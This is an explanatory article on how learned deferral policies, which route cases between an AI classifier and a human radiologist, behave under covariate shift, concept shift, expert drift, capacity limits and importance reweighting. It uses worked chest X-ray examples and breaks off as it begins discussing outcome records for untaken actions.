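# Covariate shift in learned deferral policies: what happens when new cases differ from the historical ones

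## What a deferral policy is and what can change after deployment

A deferral policy is a rule for determining whether an AI system decides a case alone or hands it to a human. Content moderation on large online platforms works roughly this way, with software handling the posts that are easy to classify and human moderators reviewing the rest. Developers usually learn the policy from historical cases, for which they know both the true outcome and what the human decided. The model that carries out the policy is called a router, and training one is usually called learning to defer. The method relies on the cases the router receives after deployment resembling the historical ones. Often they don't, for example because a hospital has bought a new scanner or started taking patients from another town. One version of this problem is known in statistics as covariate shift, in which the proportions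 of different kinds of case change but the link between a case's features and its outcome stays the same.

*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. Either an AI or a radiologist makes the diagnosis from each X-ray. One reason to divide the work this way, rather than show the radiologist the AI's answer as a second opinion, is that people rely too much on the AI's answer when it is wrong.

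### The error of the pair and the best rule

Write x for what the system records about a case (the film, perhaps the patient's age) and y for the truth, pneumonia or no pneumonia. The AI's classifier h gives the diagnosis h(x), and the radiologist gives the diagnosis m. The router r takes the value 0 when the AI decides and 1 when the radiologist does. The combined error of the pair is then

L(h, r) = P(r(x) = 0 and h(x) ≠ y) + P(r(x) = 1 and m ≠ y)

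so each film counts once, against whoever decided it. The share of films with r(x) = 0 is the coverage.

The radiologist may know things that x leaves out, such as the patient's history, so the router cannot predict m exactly. It can at best learn how often the radiologist is right on films that look like x. To learn this, it needs historical cases that include x, y and m, with y and m coming from different people. Mozannar and colleagues suggest taking y from a consensus of three or more radiologists and m from a single radiologist who had no part in the consensus. Such data are expensive, and the datasets tend to be small.

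Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved what the best pair looks like when nothing limits how many cases the human can take. The classifier picks the most probable diagnosis, and the router defers exactly when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x)

The left side of the condition is the radiologist's chance of being right on a film like x, and the right side is the best possible classifier's chance. Neither depends on any other film, so how often films like x arrive doesn't affect who should read this one, as long as the radiologists have time to read all the films deferred to them.

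Asking a human usually costs something, and the rule extends easily to a fixed cost c, as Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues showed in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023). They studied cascades, in which a cheap model passes some cases to an expensive one, but the mathematics is the same. The quantity that matters is the human advantage:

a(x) = P(m = y | x) − P(h(x) = y | x) − c

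The router should defer when a(x) is positive. Jitkrittum and colleagues also derived how much routing errors increase the loss. Each misrouted case adds the absolute value of a(x), and the overall increase is the average of these amounts over the cases that actually arrive.

The case mix, meaning the shares in which different kinds of case arrive, does affect that average. Suppose the radiologist's advantage on patients with old lung scars is 8 percentage points, and a router wrongly leaves all their films to the AI. If these films make up 5% of the total, the mistake lowers the average by 0.4 points. If the hospital then begins to serve a former mining town and the share rises to 30%, the mistake lowers the average by 2.4 points, even though neither the router nor the right decision for any film has changed.

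### Why the AI's confidence is not enough

An older approach uses only the AI's confidence to decide when to defer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 studied classifiers that may decline to answer. Chow's rule is to decline when the highest class probability falls below a threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), declining is penalized a fifth as much as an error, so with two classes the classifier should answer only when one of them has a probability above 0.8. Confidence-based deferral applies the same idea to a team by sending the radiologist every film on which the AI's confidence is low.

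Deferring whenever the model has low confidence can go wrong if the human is no better on those cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on the non-pigmented kind. A confidence threshold would send those patients to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting non-pigmented melanoma, the model should decide despite its low confidence. They therefore modelled the human as well as the AI. They also proved that deferral reduces to Chow's setting when the human's expected loss is the same on every case, which is a strong assumption to make about a radiologist.

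Jitkrittum and colleagues found a matching result for cascades. Deferring based only on the first decider's confidence works if the second decider is equally accurate on all cases, but it can fail badly if the second decider is a specialist. It also wastes effort on cases whose labels are too noisy for any decider to predict well.

Distribution shift is another way a deferral policy can fail, since confidence that was reliable on historical cases may be unreliable on new ones. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to decline a case. The case may be ambiguous, or it may be novel, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Low confidence is a reasonable sign of ambiguity but a much poorer sign of novelty, because a classifier can assign a high probability to the wrong diagnosis when a film is of a kind absent from its training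 data.

### How a router learns

The combined error is a count of mistakes. Counts move in jumps, and the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag therefore replaced it with a smooth stand-in, a surrogate loss, by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. A network that chooses among K diagnoses gets K + 1 outputs, and a softmax function turns these into positive shares q that add up to one. The loss on one historical case is

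−log q(y) − 1[m = y] · log q(defer)

where 1[m = y] equals 1 if the radiologist was right and 0 otherwise. Every film pushes up the share of its true diagnosis. Films that the radiologist read correctly also push up the share of "defer". In use, the system defers when "defer" has a share at least as large as that of every diagnosis.

Averaged over many films with the same x, the loss is smallest when q(k) = P(y = k | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x)) and q(defer) = P(m = y | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x)). The denominators are equal, so comparing the shares gives the same decision as comparing the two chances in the best rule. If a film has a 70% chance of pneumonia and the radiologist is right on 90% of such films, the shares are 0.37 for pneumonia, 0.16 for no pneumonia and 0.47 for "defer", so the film goes to the radiologist.

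With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training on this loss produces the best rule. A limited network has no such guarantee. Mozannar and colleagues built a simple test in which a linear classifier and a linear router could together make no errors, but neither the softmax loss nor the other earlier methods they tried found a good pair. The guarantee also covers only kinds of film that occur among the historical cases. For other kinds, no term of the loss constrains the network's outputs, so the router's behaviour depends on how the network extrapolates.

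Developers could also train two separate models, one for the diagnosis and one to predict whether the radiologist will be right, and compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag object that a classifier trained separately cannot adapt to the human. If its capacity is limited, it uses some of that capacity on films the radiologist would have handled anyway. They compared the approaches on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated human who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the other five. With 2,000 training images, the separate models reached 62.3% combined accuracy and the joint network reached 70.1%.

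However, a classifier that has specialised in its own share of the films is weaker on those meant for the radiologist, so it does more harm if the router later gives it one of those films by mistake.

### Covariate shift, concept shift and expert drift

Three changes after deployment matter for a deferral policy, and they affect different parts of the set-up.

| Change | What moves | Best decision for a given film |
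|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each kind of film arrives | Stays the same, provided the radiologist is as accurate on it as before |
| Concept shift | How likely a given film is to mean pneumonia | Can change |
| Expert drift | How accurate the radiologist is on a given kind of film | Can change |

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define covariate shift as a change in P(x) with P(y | x) unchanged. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives new scanners, new imaging protocols and new patient populations as the usual causes in medical imaging. As an example of a difference in population, *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) notes that rural hospitals see more chronic obstructive pulmonary disease than urban ones. If a router trained in a city hospital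 starts to receive films from a rural one, more of those films will show damaged lungs. The change is pure covariate shift if a film of a given appearance is still as likely to mean pneumonia as it was in the city.

The definition of covariate shift covers x and y but not m. The best rule stays the best after the shift only if P(m = y | x) also stays the same, and it may not. For example, a radiologist who used to check the patient's full record can't do so if the rural hospital keeps its records in another system. The radiologist is then right less often, even though the relationship between the films and the disease hasn't changed.

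An outbreak of pneumonia causes concept shift. Suppose a faint shadow appears on the films of 60% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. When 5% of patients have the disease, a film with the shadow means pneumonia 24% of the time. When 30% have it, the same film means pneumonia 72% of the time. A classifier that keeps answering "no pneumonia" on these films drops from 76% to 28% accuracy, and a radiologist who has heard about the outbreak probably does much better. Moreno-Torres and colleagues would call the outbreak a prior probability shift, because the change began with the frequency of the disease. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) classifies outbreaks as label shift, but under any of these names P(y | x) changes for the router.

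Changes in treatment can also change the relation between patient records and outcomes. Chen and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, contrary to the clinical literature, because hospitals had been treating those patients more intensively. If hospitals stopped the extra treatment, patients with the same records would have worse outcomes.

The outbreak also shows that covariate shift is an imperfect description of change in medicine. Moreno-Torres and colleagues restrict the term to problems where the features cause the outcome, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In diagnosis, the disease causes the features, so a new population with more disease will tend to change P(y | x) along with P(x). Pure covariate shift in radiology is therefore an idealisation. It is most realistic when the population changes in a feature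 that x records, such as when more patients are over 70 and x includes age.

Terminology also varies between papers. Chen and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in P(y | x), and Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that defined covariate shift as the same change.

In expert drift, the human's accuracy changes over time while the films and the disease stay the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a radiologist who tires over a shift of ten hours or more and perhaps recovers for a while after lunch. The radiologist's chance of being right on a given film then depends on the time t, and so does the best deferral rule. The AI may need to keep a film at five in the afternoon that it should have sent to the radiologist at nine in the morning.

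### Two estimates that can fail

The best rule compares the AI's and the human's true chances of being right, but the router has only learned estimates of them. The estimate for the human can be poor even before the cases shift. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained a router with the softmax loss on CIFAR-10 and a simulated human who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. For 39.4% of the test images, the network's outputs implied that the human's chance of being right was above 100%. The router can still send such a case to the right place, because it only compares the softmax outputs with each other, but the implied number is not a valid probability. Their alternative trains a separate yes-or-no output for each answer, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. It reduced the average gap between estimated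 and actual human accuracy to 3.0 percentage points, from 7.6 for the softmax version with estimates capped at 100%.

On the AI side, *From Adults to Children* (Inácio, Proença and Neves, 2026) adapted eight image models to adult chest X-rays and tested them on children's. The models scored around 92% on adults and around 78% on children at ranking films with a finding above films without it, where 50% is chance. Every model lost more than ten points, and a high score on adults did not guarantee a small loss. The two datasets differed in more than case mix, because disease rates vary with age and the adult labels pooled three radiologists' readings, while the children's labels came from one. The test also measured how well the models ranked films, whereas a router depends on whether the AI's estimated accuracy falls along with its real accuracy. If the estimate stays at the adult level, the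 router leaves the AI with films that it should hand over to a person.

The radiologist might also be less accurate on children, and a router trained on adults has no data on that either. The router assigns each film based only on the difference between its accuracy estimates for the classifier and the radiologist. If both estimates are too high by the same amount, every film still goes to the right reader, so a fall in the classifier's accuracy does not by itself show that deferral has gone wrong.

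Errors in the estimate of the human's accuracy are also harder to notice once the policy is in use. The hospital can check the radiologist only on films the radiologist reads, a limit that Mou and colleagues build into their tests. If the router underrates the radiologist on children's films and sends them all to the AI, the hospital gets no new readings that could correct the estimate.

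## When a new mix of cases changes which decisions should go to a human

Even a router with perfect estimates may have to change some of its decisions when the case mix changes. The decisions can stay the same if the radiologist has time for every film worth deferring and the router's inputs capture what distinguishes one film from another. If either condition fails, the best decision for a film can depend on which other films arrive.

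### The best rule when human time is unlimited

Take the classifier h as given, and ignore the cost of asking. The accuracy of the pair is then

accuracy = Σ over x of P(x) · [P(h(x) = y | x) + r(x) · a(x)]

The router controls only r(x), which should be 1 when a(x) is positive. P(x) multiplies each film's contribution, but a positive multiplier can't change the sign of a(x), so the best decision for each film is the same under every case mix. Mozannar and Sontag's proof has the same structure, since they minimise the loss separately at each x and only then average over x.

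This still assumes that the radiologist's accuracy on each kind of film stays the same, but a new case mix can lower it by adding work and tiring the radiologist.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital receives three kinds of film: A from patients under 70 without lung scars, B from patients over 70 without scars, and C from patients with scars. It then starts serving a former mining town with an older population.

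| Kind | AI accuracy | Radiologist accuracy | Human advantage (points) | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | −5 | 70% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 90% | +10 | 20% | 30% |
| C | 60% | 85% | +25 | 10% | 30% |

The router should defer B and C in both periods. The radiologist's share of the films rises from 30% to 60%, and the pair's accuracy falls from 93% to 90.5%. No router could have prevented that fall, because every film already goes to the more accurate reader.

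### When the radiologist cannot read every film

Now suppose the radiologist can read at most a share b of the films. A film should then go to the radiologist only if the radiologist is better than the AI on it, and by a larger margin than on the films left out.

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that the best rule under such a limit defers a film when a(x) is greater than a threshold t, where

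t = the value of τ ≥ 0 that minimises τ · b + E[max(a(x) − τ, 0)]

We can read τ in the formula as a penalty for each deferral. With this penalty, a router defers only the films on which the advantage exceeds τ. If τ rises slightly, the first term grows at rate b and the second shrinks at a rate equal to the share of films with an advantage above τ. The minimum is where the two rates match, so exactly a share b of the films have an advantage above t. If the share of films with a positive advantage is less than b, t is zero and the unlimited rule applies again.

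E is an average over the case mix, so the rule again depends on P(x). With b at 20%, before the change, C takes up half of the radiologist's time and half of the B films take up the rest, so the threshold t is 10 points and accuracy is 92%. After the change, C alone makes up 30% of the films, so t rises to 25 points and the radiologist reads two thirds of C and none of B. Accuracy falls to 85%. Compared with unlimited human time, the limit lowered accuracy by 1 point before the change and lowers it by 5.5 points afterwards.

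If the hospital keeps the old rule, which defers all of C and half of B, the router will send the radiologist 45% of the films. At 1,000 films a day, that is 450, but the radiologist can read only 200. If the rest wait, the backlog grows by 250 films a day. If 250 films chosen at random go back to the AI instead, accuracy is 84%, one percentage point below what the same amount of human work could achieve.

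| Policy | Read by the radiologist, before / after | Accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0% / 0% | 88.5% / 80% |
| Best rule, no limit | 30% / 60% | 93% / 90.5% |
| Best rule, 20% limit | 20% / 20% | 92% / 85% |
| Old 20% rule, excess returned to the AI at random | 20% / 20% | 92% / 84% |

The order of priority stays the same, with C before B and B before A. Covariate shift changes only how far down that order the hospital can go. A router that stores its estimate of a(x) can therefore find the new threshold by ranking recent films by that estimate, without knowing their true diagnoses, provided its estimates are still accurate.

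Many systems use a fixed charge τ per deferral instead of a limit on the deferral rate. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes this charge as a Lagrange multiplier for such a limit. A charge that suits one mix of cases can be wrong for another. At 15 points per deferral, the router in the example sends only C to the radiologist, which means 10% of the films before the change and 30% after it. Finding the right charge by trial can require training a new router for each candidate value. The paper's method avoids this by moving a threshold on the scores of an already trained router.

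Human reviewers can also be temporarily overloaded, as happened when Waymo's robotaxis sent more requests than its remote staff could handle. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best rule for deferral when deferred cases wait in a queue. In its model, a language model answers each question with a confidence level, and experts who are always right review the deferred answers. The best rule defers an answer when its expected error cost exceeds the marginal cost of deferral. This marginal cost is the cost of the review plus the expected increase in later costs from having one more case in the queue. It depends on how often each confidence level occurs among incoming questions and on the length of the queue, so the system may defer an answer when the queue is empty but not when it is long.

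In a test on 50,000 medical exam questions, a learning method that takes the queue into account did as well as one that ignores it when the experts cleared each question before the next one arrived. When the experts were slower, only the queue-aware method kept its losses low. The analysis assumes that the mix of confidence levels is constant over time, so it does not directly cover a shift. But the system has a confidence level for every question, including those it never defers, so it can estimate a new mix by counting how often each level occurs.

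Another approach is to assign cases in batches. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that case-by-case rules do not work for a team of fraud analysts, because an analyst who was better than everyone else on every case would get them all. Their system estimates how likely the AI and each analyst are to be right on each case. A solver then assigns the whole batch within limits that the company sets at the time of use. Because the solver handles each batch separately, the threshold adjusts to the case mix without anyone computing it. In tests with nine simulated analysts, the system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The tests did not isolate the effect of a changed mix, so the argument for using batches under covariate shift rests mainly on how the method works.

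### Ties and other constraints

When many films have the same advantage, a threshold may not be able to match the number sent to the radiologist's capacity. In the example, all C films are tied at 25 points. After the mix changes, a threshold slightly below 25 points sends all of them to the radiologist and one slightly above sends none, so no threshold gives the 20% that the radiologist can read.

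Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, close this gap by letting the router choose at random among tied cases. To fill the remaining capacity, it defers half of the B films before the change and two thirds of the C films after it. Without randomness, the router has to treat all films with the same x alike. Choosing the best set of kinds to defer is then a version of the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit), which Charusaie and Samadi prove is NP-hard. In the example, no kind fits within the 20% limit after the change, so a router without randomness could defer nothing, and accuracy would be 80% instead of 85%. Real films vary enough that exact ties should be rare, so a plain threshold will usually come close to the optimum.

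Their framework also covers constraints other than human time. For each case, the router scores every option, using P(y = k | x) for giving diagnosis k and P(m = y | x) for deferring. Each constraint adds a penalty to some of the options, multiplied by a constant, and the router picks the option with the highest score after penalties. For a capacity limit, the penalty is 1 for deferring and 0 for every diagnosis, which gives the same threshold as before. The constants have to make the constraints hold on average over the case mix, so they generally change when the mix does.

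With a fairness constraint, the penalty depends directly on the case mix. Suppose the hospital wants the system to report pneumonia equally often in two groups of patients. The best rule then shifts each group's scores by an amount inversely proportional to the group's share of all patients. The smaller group gets the larger shift because changing its decisions has less effect on overall accuracy. If that group grows from 10% to 30% of patients, the best diagnosis or the best reader for the same film from that group may change.

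Another constraint limits how often the AI may decide cases from a separate distribution of unfamiliar cases. The more common a case is in that distribution compared with the historical one, the more strongly the rule favours the human. In the simplest version, the developer counts any case that was rare in the historical data as unfamiliar, and the rule favours the human by the same extra amount for all such cases. But the developer has to specify the unfamiliar distribution in advance, and the cases that arrive may differ from it.

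Charusaie and Samadi also show that a constraint tuned on n validation cases holds on new cases up to an error that shrinks roughly as √(log n / n). This guarantee assumes that the validation cases and the new cases come from the same distribution. In the example, even with unlimited validation films from the old mix, the tuned rule would send the radiologist 45% of the new films instead of 20%.

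### Why "defer" labels are not enough

One shortcut is to label each historical case "defer" or "keep" and train the router to predict the label. Okati and colleagues similarly rank the historical cases by the AI's loss minus the human's, mark the top share b for deferral, and train a second model to predict which cases are marked.

Charusaie and Samadi prove that such labels do not contain enough information to find the best rule, even without a capacity limit. Suppose a case gets the label "defer" only if the human was right and the AI wrong. They then compare two situations in which the features carry no information:

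| | Human right, AI wrong | Both right | AI right, human wrong | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First situation | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | Defer everything, error 0 |
| Second situation | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | Keep everything, error 1/3 |

In both situations a third of the cases have the label "defer", and no amount of labelled data would be enough to determine which situation the router is in. Using the wrong rule raises the error from 0 to 1/3 in the first situation and from 1/3 to 2/3 in the second. The paper gives 2/3 for both, but this mistake does not affect the argument. The proof also covers the other ways of labelling cases where the human and the model were both right or both wrong.

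The same thing can happen in the hospital. If the errors of the AI and the radiologist are independent, the radiologist is right and the AI wrong on 4.5% of A films, 18% of B films and 34% of C films. "Keep" is the more common label for every kind, so a router that predicts the more common label never defers. If the developers instead label a film "keep" only when the AI was right and the radiologist wrong, "defer" becomes the more common label for every kind, and the router wrongly defers A films as well.

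Dropping the films on which both were right or both were wrong would solve this problem, since the remaining films show who is right more often. It would not be enough under a capacity limit, where the hospital also needs to know how large the advantage is. The proof applies to losses that count mistakes, so it does not strictly rule out the method of Okati and colleagues when the AI's loss is a graded quantity. But their labels have another weakness under covariate shift. The old threshold is built into them, because whether a historical film made the top 20% depended on the other films in the data. With separate estimates of the two accuracies, the hospital can move the threshold without retraining.

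### Features the router cannot see

So far the router could tell the three kinds apart. Now suppose the hospital doesn't give it the patient's age, and it can't work out the age from the film. To the router, A and B are then a single kind, and the best it can do is act on their average:

before: (70 · (−5) + 20 · 10) / 90 = −1.7 points

after: (40 · (−5) + 30 · 10) / 70 = +1.4 points

Before the change, the router should keep both A and B for the AI. Afterwards it should defer both to the radiologist, who also gets C, so the AI reads no films. The best decision for the same recorded features has reversed even though there is no limit on human time. Accuracy after the change is 88.5% if the router switches and 87.5% if it doesn't. It would have been 90.5% if the patient's age had been available.

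With age in the features, this was pure covariate shift. Without age, the AI's accuracy on the merged kind of case falls from 91.7% to 88.6%. If the AI doesn't have age either, this drop means P(y | x) has changed, so the hospital sees concept shift in the recorded features. More generally, *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a hidden variable affects both the features and the outcome, a change in that variable's distribution can produce covariate shift, label shift and concept shift at the same time.

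Human accuracy can appear to change in the same way. If the router could not tell B from C, the radiologist's average on the merged kind would fall from 88.3% to 87.5%, even though the radiologist would be as accurate as before on each. Someone monitoring the hospital might mistake this for expert drift.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) demonstrates the effect with a model that predicts employment. The researchers trained it on people in West Virginia, deliberately leaving out education, and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Because education affects employment, the relation between the remaining features and employment differed between the two states. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that missing variables make such changes common in tabular data, whereas image data mostly undergo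 covariate shift because people label images consistently. Chest X-rays fall in between, because they are images but the diagnosis often depends on facts found only in the patient's record.

The usual corrections for covariate shift do not help here. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022) finds that if the mix of hidden subgroups has changed at all, an estimate that assumes covariate shift is wrong. In the hospital, a correction could account for the merged kind's fall from 90% to 70% of all films, but not for B's rise from 22% to 43% of that kind.

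More information about the hidden variable does help. Reddy and colleagues ran a simulation in which the outcome rose with a feature in every environment, but a regression on the pooled data had a negative slope, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean and spread of the feature, corrected the sign. Adding a feature related to the hidden variable improved the predictions further. The hospital's obvious remedy is to record age. If it can't, the patient's home district might serve as a partial substitute, since the town's population is older.

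Mou and colleagues' router applies the same idea to the human expert. Its inputs include the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers, a proxy for fatigue and other conditions that can't be seen in the case itself.

### Too few cases or too simple a router

A router can have all the relevant features and still be too simple to use them. Suppose the hospital records age, but the router has to apply one rule to both A and B. The arithmetic is the same as with the missing feature, so the best rule is to keep both before the change and defer both after it. In this case, though, the right decision for each film stays the same, and only the best compromise changes. A more flexible router would solve this problem, but it couldn't make up for an age that nobody recorded.

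Reddy and colleagues cite a theoretical result that supports this distinction. Under covariate shift, ordinary maximum-likelihood training is already the best approach in the worst case, as long as the model is well specified, meaning that it can represent the true relation. A model that can't represent it has to trade errors on some cases against errors on others, and training gives more weight to the cases that were more common in the historical data.

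Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only draw a straight line. No straight line can separate the larger group, but the human classifies it perfectly. A classifier trained on its own is likely to separate neither group, whereas joint training lets it leave the larger group to the human and handle the smaller one itself. This division remains the best one for any mix of the two groups, provided the human can handle all of the group left to them.

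Alves and colleagues object that in practice there are often too few people to decide every case the AI should defer, so the AI has to decide some of the cases on which joint training has left it weakest. A shift in the case mix has the same effect under a capacity limit. Suppose joint training had reduced the AI's accuracy on C from 60% to 40%. With the old mix and the 20% limit, this would not have lowered the pair's accuracy, because the radiologist read every C film. With the new mix, the AI has to decide a third of the C films, and the pair's accuracy would be 83% instead of 85%.

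Even a flexible router can learn the wrong rule from a small dataset. If the hospital has 100 historical films, only about 10 of them are of kind C. The radiologist's true advantage on C is 25 points, but if errors are independent, there is a 15% chance that the radiologist does no better than the AI on those 10 films. With no limit on human time, a router that leaves C to the AI as a result would lower the hospital's accuracy by 2.5 points under the old mix and 7.5 under the new one. Giving the historical C films more weight in training can move a router that is too simple towards the new compromise, but it adds no information about who is more accurate on C.

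## Reweighting historical cases to match new ones

When the best compromise depends on the case mix, developers can train the router as if the historical cases had arrived in the new proportions. Importance weighting does this by weighting each historical case according to how much more or less common similar cases have become. Shimodaira (2000) analysed this method for ordinary statistical models in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. It also applies to the deferral loss, with one extra assumption about the human.

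### Deriving the weights

Call the two case mixes P_old and P_new, and let e(x) be the chance that the pair gets a film with features x wrong:

e(x) = (1 − r(x)) · P(h(x) ≠ y | x) + r(x) · P(m ≠ y | x)

The hospital wants a low average of e(x) over new films, but it has outcomes only for historical ones. Multiplying and dividing each term by P_old(x) turns one average into the other:

Σ P_new(x) · e(x) = Σ P_old(x) · w(x) · e(x), where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

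The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. The developers multiply each historical film's loss by its weight and then train as before, whether they count mistakes directly or use the softmax loss.

The equation uses the same e(x) on both sides, so two things must stay the same. One is the relation between the film and the disease, P(y | x), which an outbreak would change. The other is the radiologist's accuracy on films with the same features, P(m = y | x), which the usual definition of covariate shift doesn't cover.

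The division also requires overlap, which means P_old(x) must be above zero wherever P_new(x) is. The finite-data guarantees in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) require a stronger form of overlap, in which the ratio stays within fixed bounds.

### Estimating the weights

Nobody knows P_old and P_new exactly, and estimating two distributions over X-ray images is hard. It is easier to train a classifier to tell historical films from new ones and convert its probabilities into weights, as Jiao and colleagues do. If s(x) is the probability that a film is new, then

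w(x) = s(x) / (1 − s(x)) · (number of historical films / number of new films)

The classifier needs no diagnoses, so the hospital can estimate the weights before anyone has established the truth for a single new film. With 1,000 films from each period, the hospital with kinds A, B and C gets these values:

| Kind | Historical films | New films | s(x) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 400 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
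| B | 200 | 300 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| C | 100 | 300 | 0.75 | 3 |

For the rule that defers B and C, the weighted historical films give an accuracy of 90.5%, which is what the pair will achieve under the new mix. The unweighted films give 93%.

The probabilities have to be accurate, because the formula magnifies errors when a probability is close to 1. If the classifier gave C films a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.75, their weight would be 9 instead of 3.

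Weighting also makes the data less informative. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative, is

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Here the rule gives 1,000² / 1,579, or about 633 films. The rule assumes that the weights are unrelated to the errors, but in this hospital the C films have both the largest weights and the highest error rate. For estimating the pair's accuracy, the 1,000 films are therefore equivalent to only about 510.

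### A kind of film that never occurred before

Suppose the hospital also opens a children's ward, and children's films, kind D, make up 10% of the new cases. No historical film is of kind D, so its weight would be 0.1 divided by 0, which is undefined. The weights of the other kinds shrink by a tenth, to 0.51, 1.35 and 2.7, and now average 0.9 over the historical films instead of 1, because the children's share of 0.1 is missing. If the developers rescale the weights to average 1, as is common, the calculation leaves out the children's films entirely.

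The weighted films still represent A, B and C correctly, but they contain no information on who should read D. The pair's accuracy on D could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall accuracy could be from 81% to 91%.

With only a few historical cases of a kind, the weight is defined but not useful. If one of the 1,000 historical films had been a child's, its weight would be 100, and the effective sample size would fall to about 89. A tenth of the training loss would then depend on whether the radiologist read that one film correctly.

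### When weighting helps and when it only adds noise

Shimodaira showed that a well-specified model needs no weighting, and Tian (2024) gives a short derivation in *Lecture 3*. Suppose some value θ* of the model's parameters θ reproduces the true relation between x and y. At any given x, the expected log loss of another θ exceeds that of θ* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, which is never negative. So θ* minimizes the expected loss at every x, and therefore under any distribution of x. Likewise, a router flexible enough to learn the right softmax shares for each kind of film needs no weighting, because multiplying the loss on C by 3 doesn't change which shares minimize it.

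Weighting does matter for the router that must apply one rule to both A and B. With weights of 0.57 and 1.5, the radiologist's average advantage on the historical A and B films rises from −1.7 to +1.4 points, so the router switches to sending both groups to the radiologist, which is the better single rule for the new mix.

The weights can use information that the router doesn't have. If the hospital's archive contains the ages of both past and new patients, but the live system doesn't pass age to the router, the developers can still weight by age during training. If nobody recorded age, A and B films get the same weight of 0.78, and the router's choice doesn't change.

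A developer who compares several routers on historical films should weight the test films to match the new cases, even when training needs no weights. Otherwise the comparison will favour whichever router suited the historical mix of cases.

Jiao and colleagues point out that a change in a feature irrelevant to the decision still alters the weights, and so adds variance, even if the developer knows the weights exactly. The added variance can be large. Suppose the hospital has two scanners that leave different marks at the edge of the film but are otherwise identical. If one scanner's share falls from 90% to 10%, the weights are 0.11 and 9, and 1,000 weighted historical films give about as much precision as 123 unweighted ones. If the developer ignored the marks, all 1,000 films would count fully.

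Their remedy is to compute the weights from a learned summary of the film instead of the film itself. The method has three stages. It learns a short representation that preserves what the features reveal about the outcome, estimates the density ratio between old and new cases in that representation, and trains a weighted predictor on top. Under strict conditions, their upper limit on the extra error shrinks as

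n^(−β / (2β + d)) instead of n^(−β / (2β + p))

where n is the number of cases, p the number of original features, d the length of the representation, and β a measure of how smooth the true relation is. With β = 2, p = 100 and d = 10, ten times as much data lowers the limit by 28% instead of 4%. On six synthetic and real datasets, the full method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared.

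Those results are for classifiers. A router would need a representation that also preserves whatever determines the radiologist's accuracy. For example, image blur may be unrelated to whether a patient has pneumonia but greatly affect whether a radiologist can see it. A representation trained only on diagnoses might discard information about blur.

Another remedy is to weaken the weighting by raising each weight to a power λ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). At λ = 0.5, the weights in the example are 0.76, 1.22 and 1.73, and the effective sample size rises from 633 to 897. But the average advantage on A and B is then −0.3 points, so the simple router still makes the wrong choice. The right λ depends on how badly the model fits, which the developer usually doesn't know.

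Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a model for each of several powers and average the models instead of choosing one power. They use the data to decide how much each model counts. If the model is misspecified, the average does as well in large samples as the best possible mixture of the candidates. If it is correct, the average concentrates near the unweighted model. They proved both results for linear regression, and in simulations their average often beat methods that pick one power. Nobody appears to have tested the approach on a router. Its logic should apply there, though averaging routers differs somewhat from averaging predictions because each film has to go to one reader.

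### Records that show only the outcome of the action taken

So far the hospital could check both the AI and the radiologist against the true diagnosis. For many decisions, though, it sees only the outcome of the option that was chosen. If a doctor admits a patient with suspected pneumonia, the hospital learns how the patient did on the ward, but not how the same patient would have done at home. A policy that would send this patient home therefore has no outcome to learn from.

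The usual solution is to learn from similar patients whom doctors did send home, and to count them for more if doctors rarely made that choice. Let a be the doctor's action, Y the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 otherwise) and π(x) the action the policy would choose. Each historical patient then gets a choice weight,

v(a, x) = 1[a = π(x)] / P(a | x)

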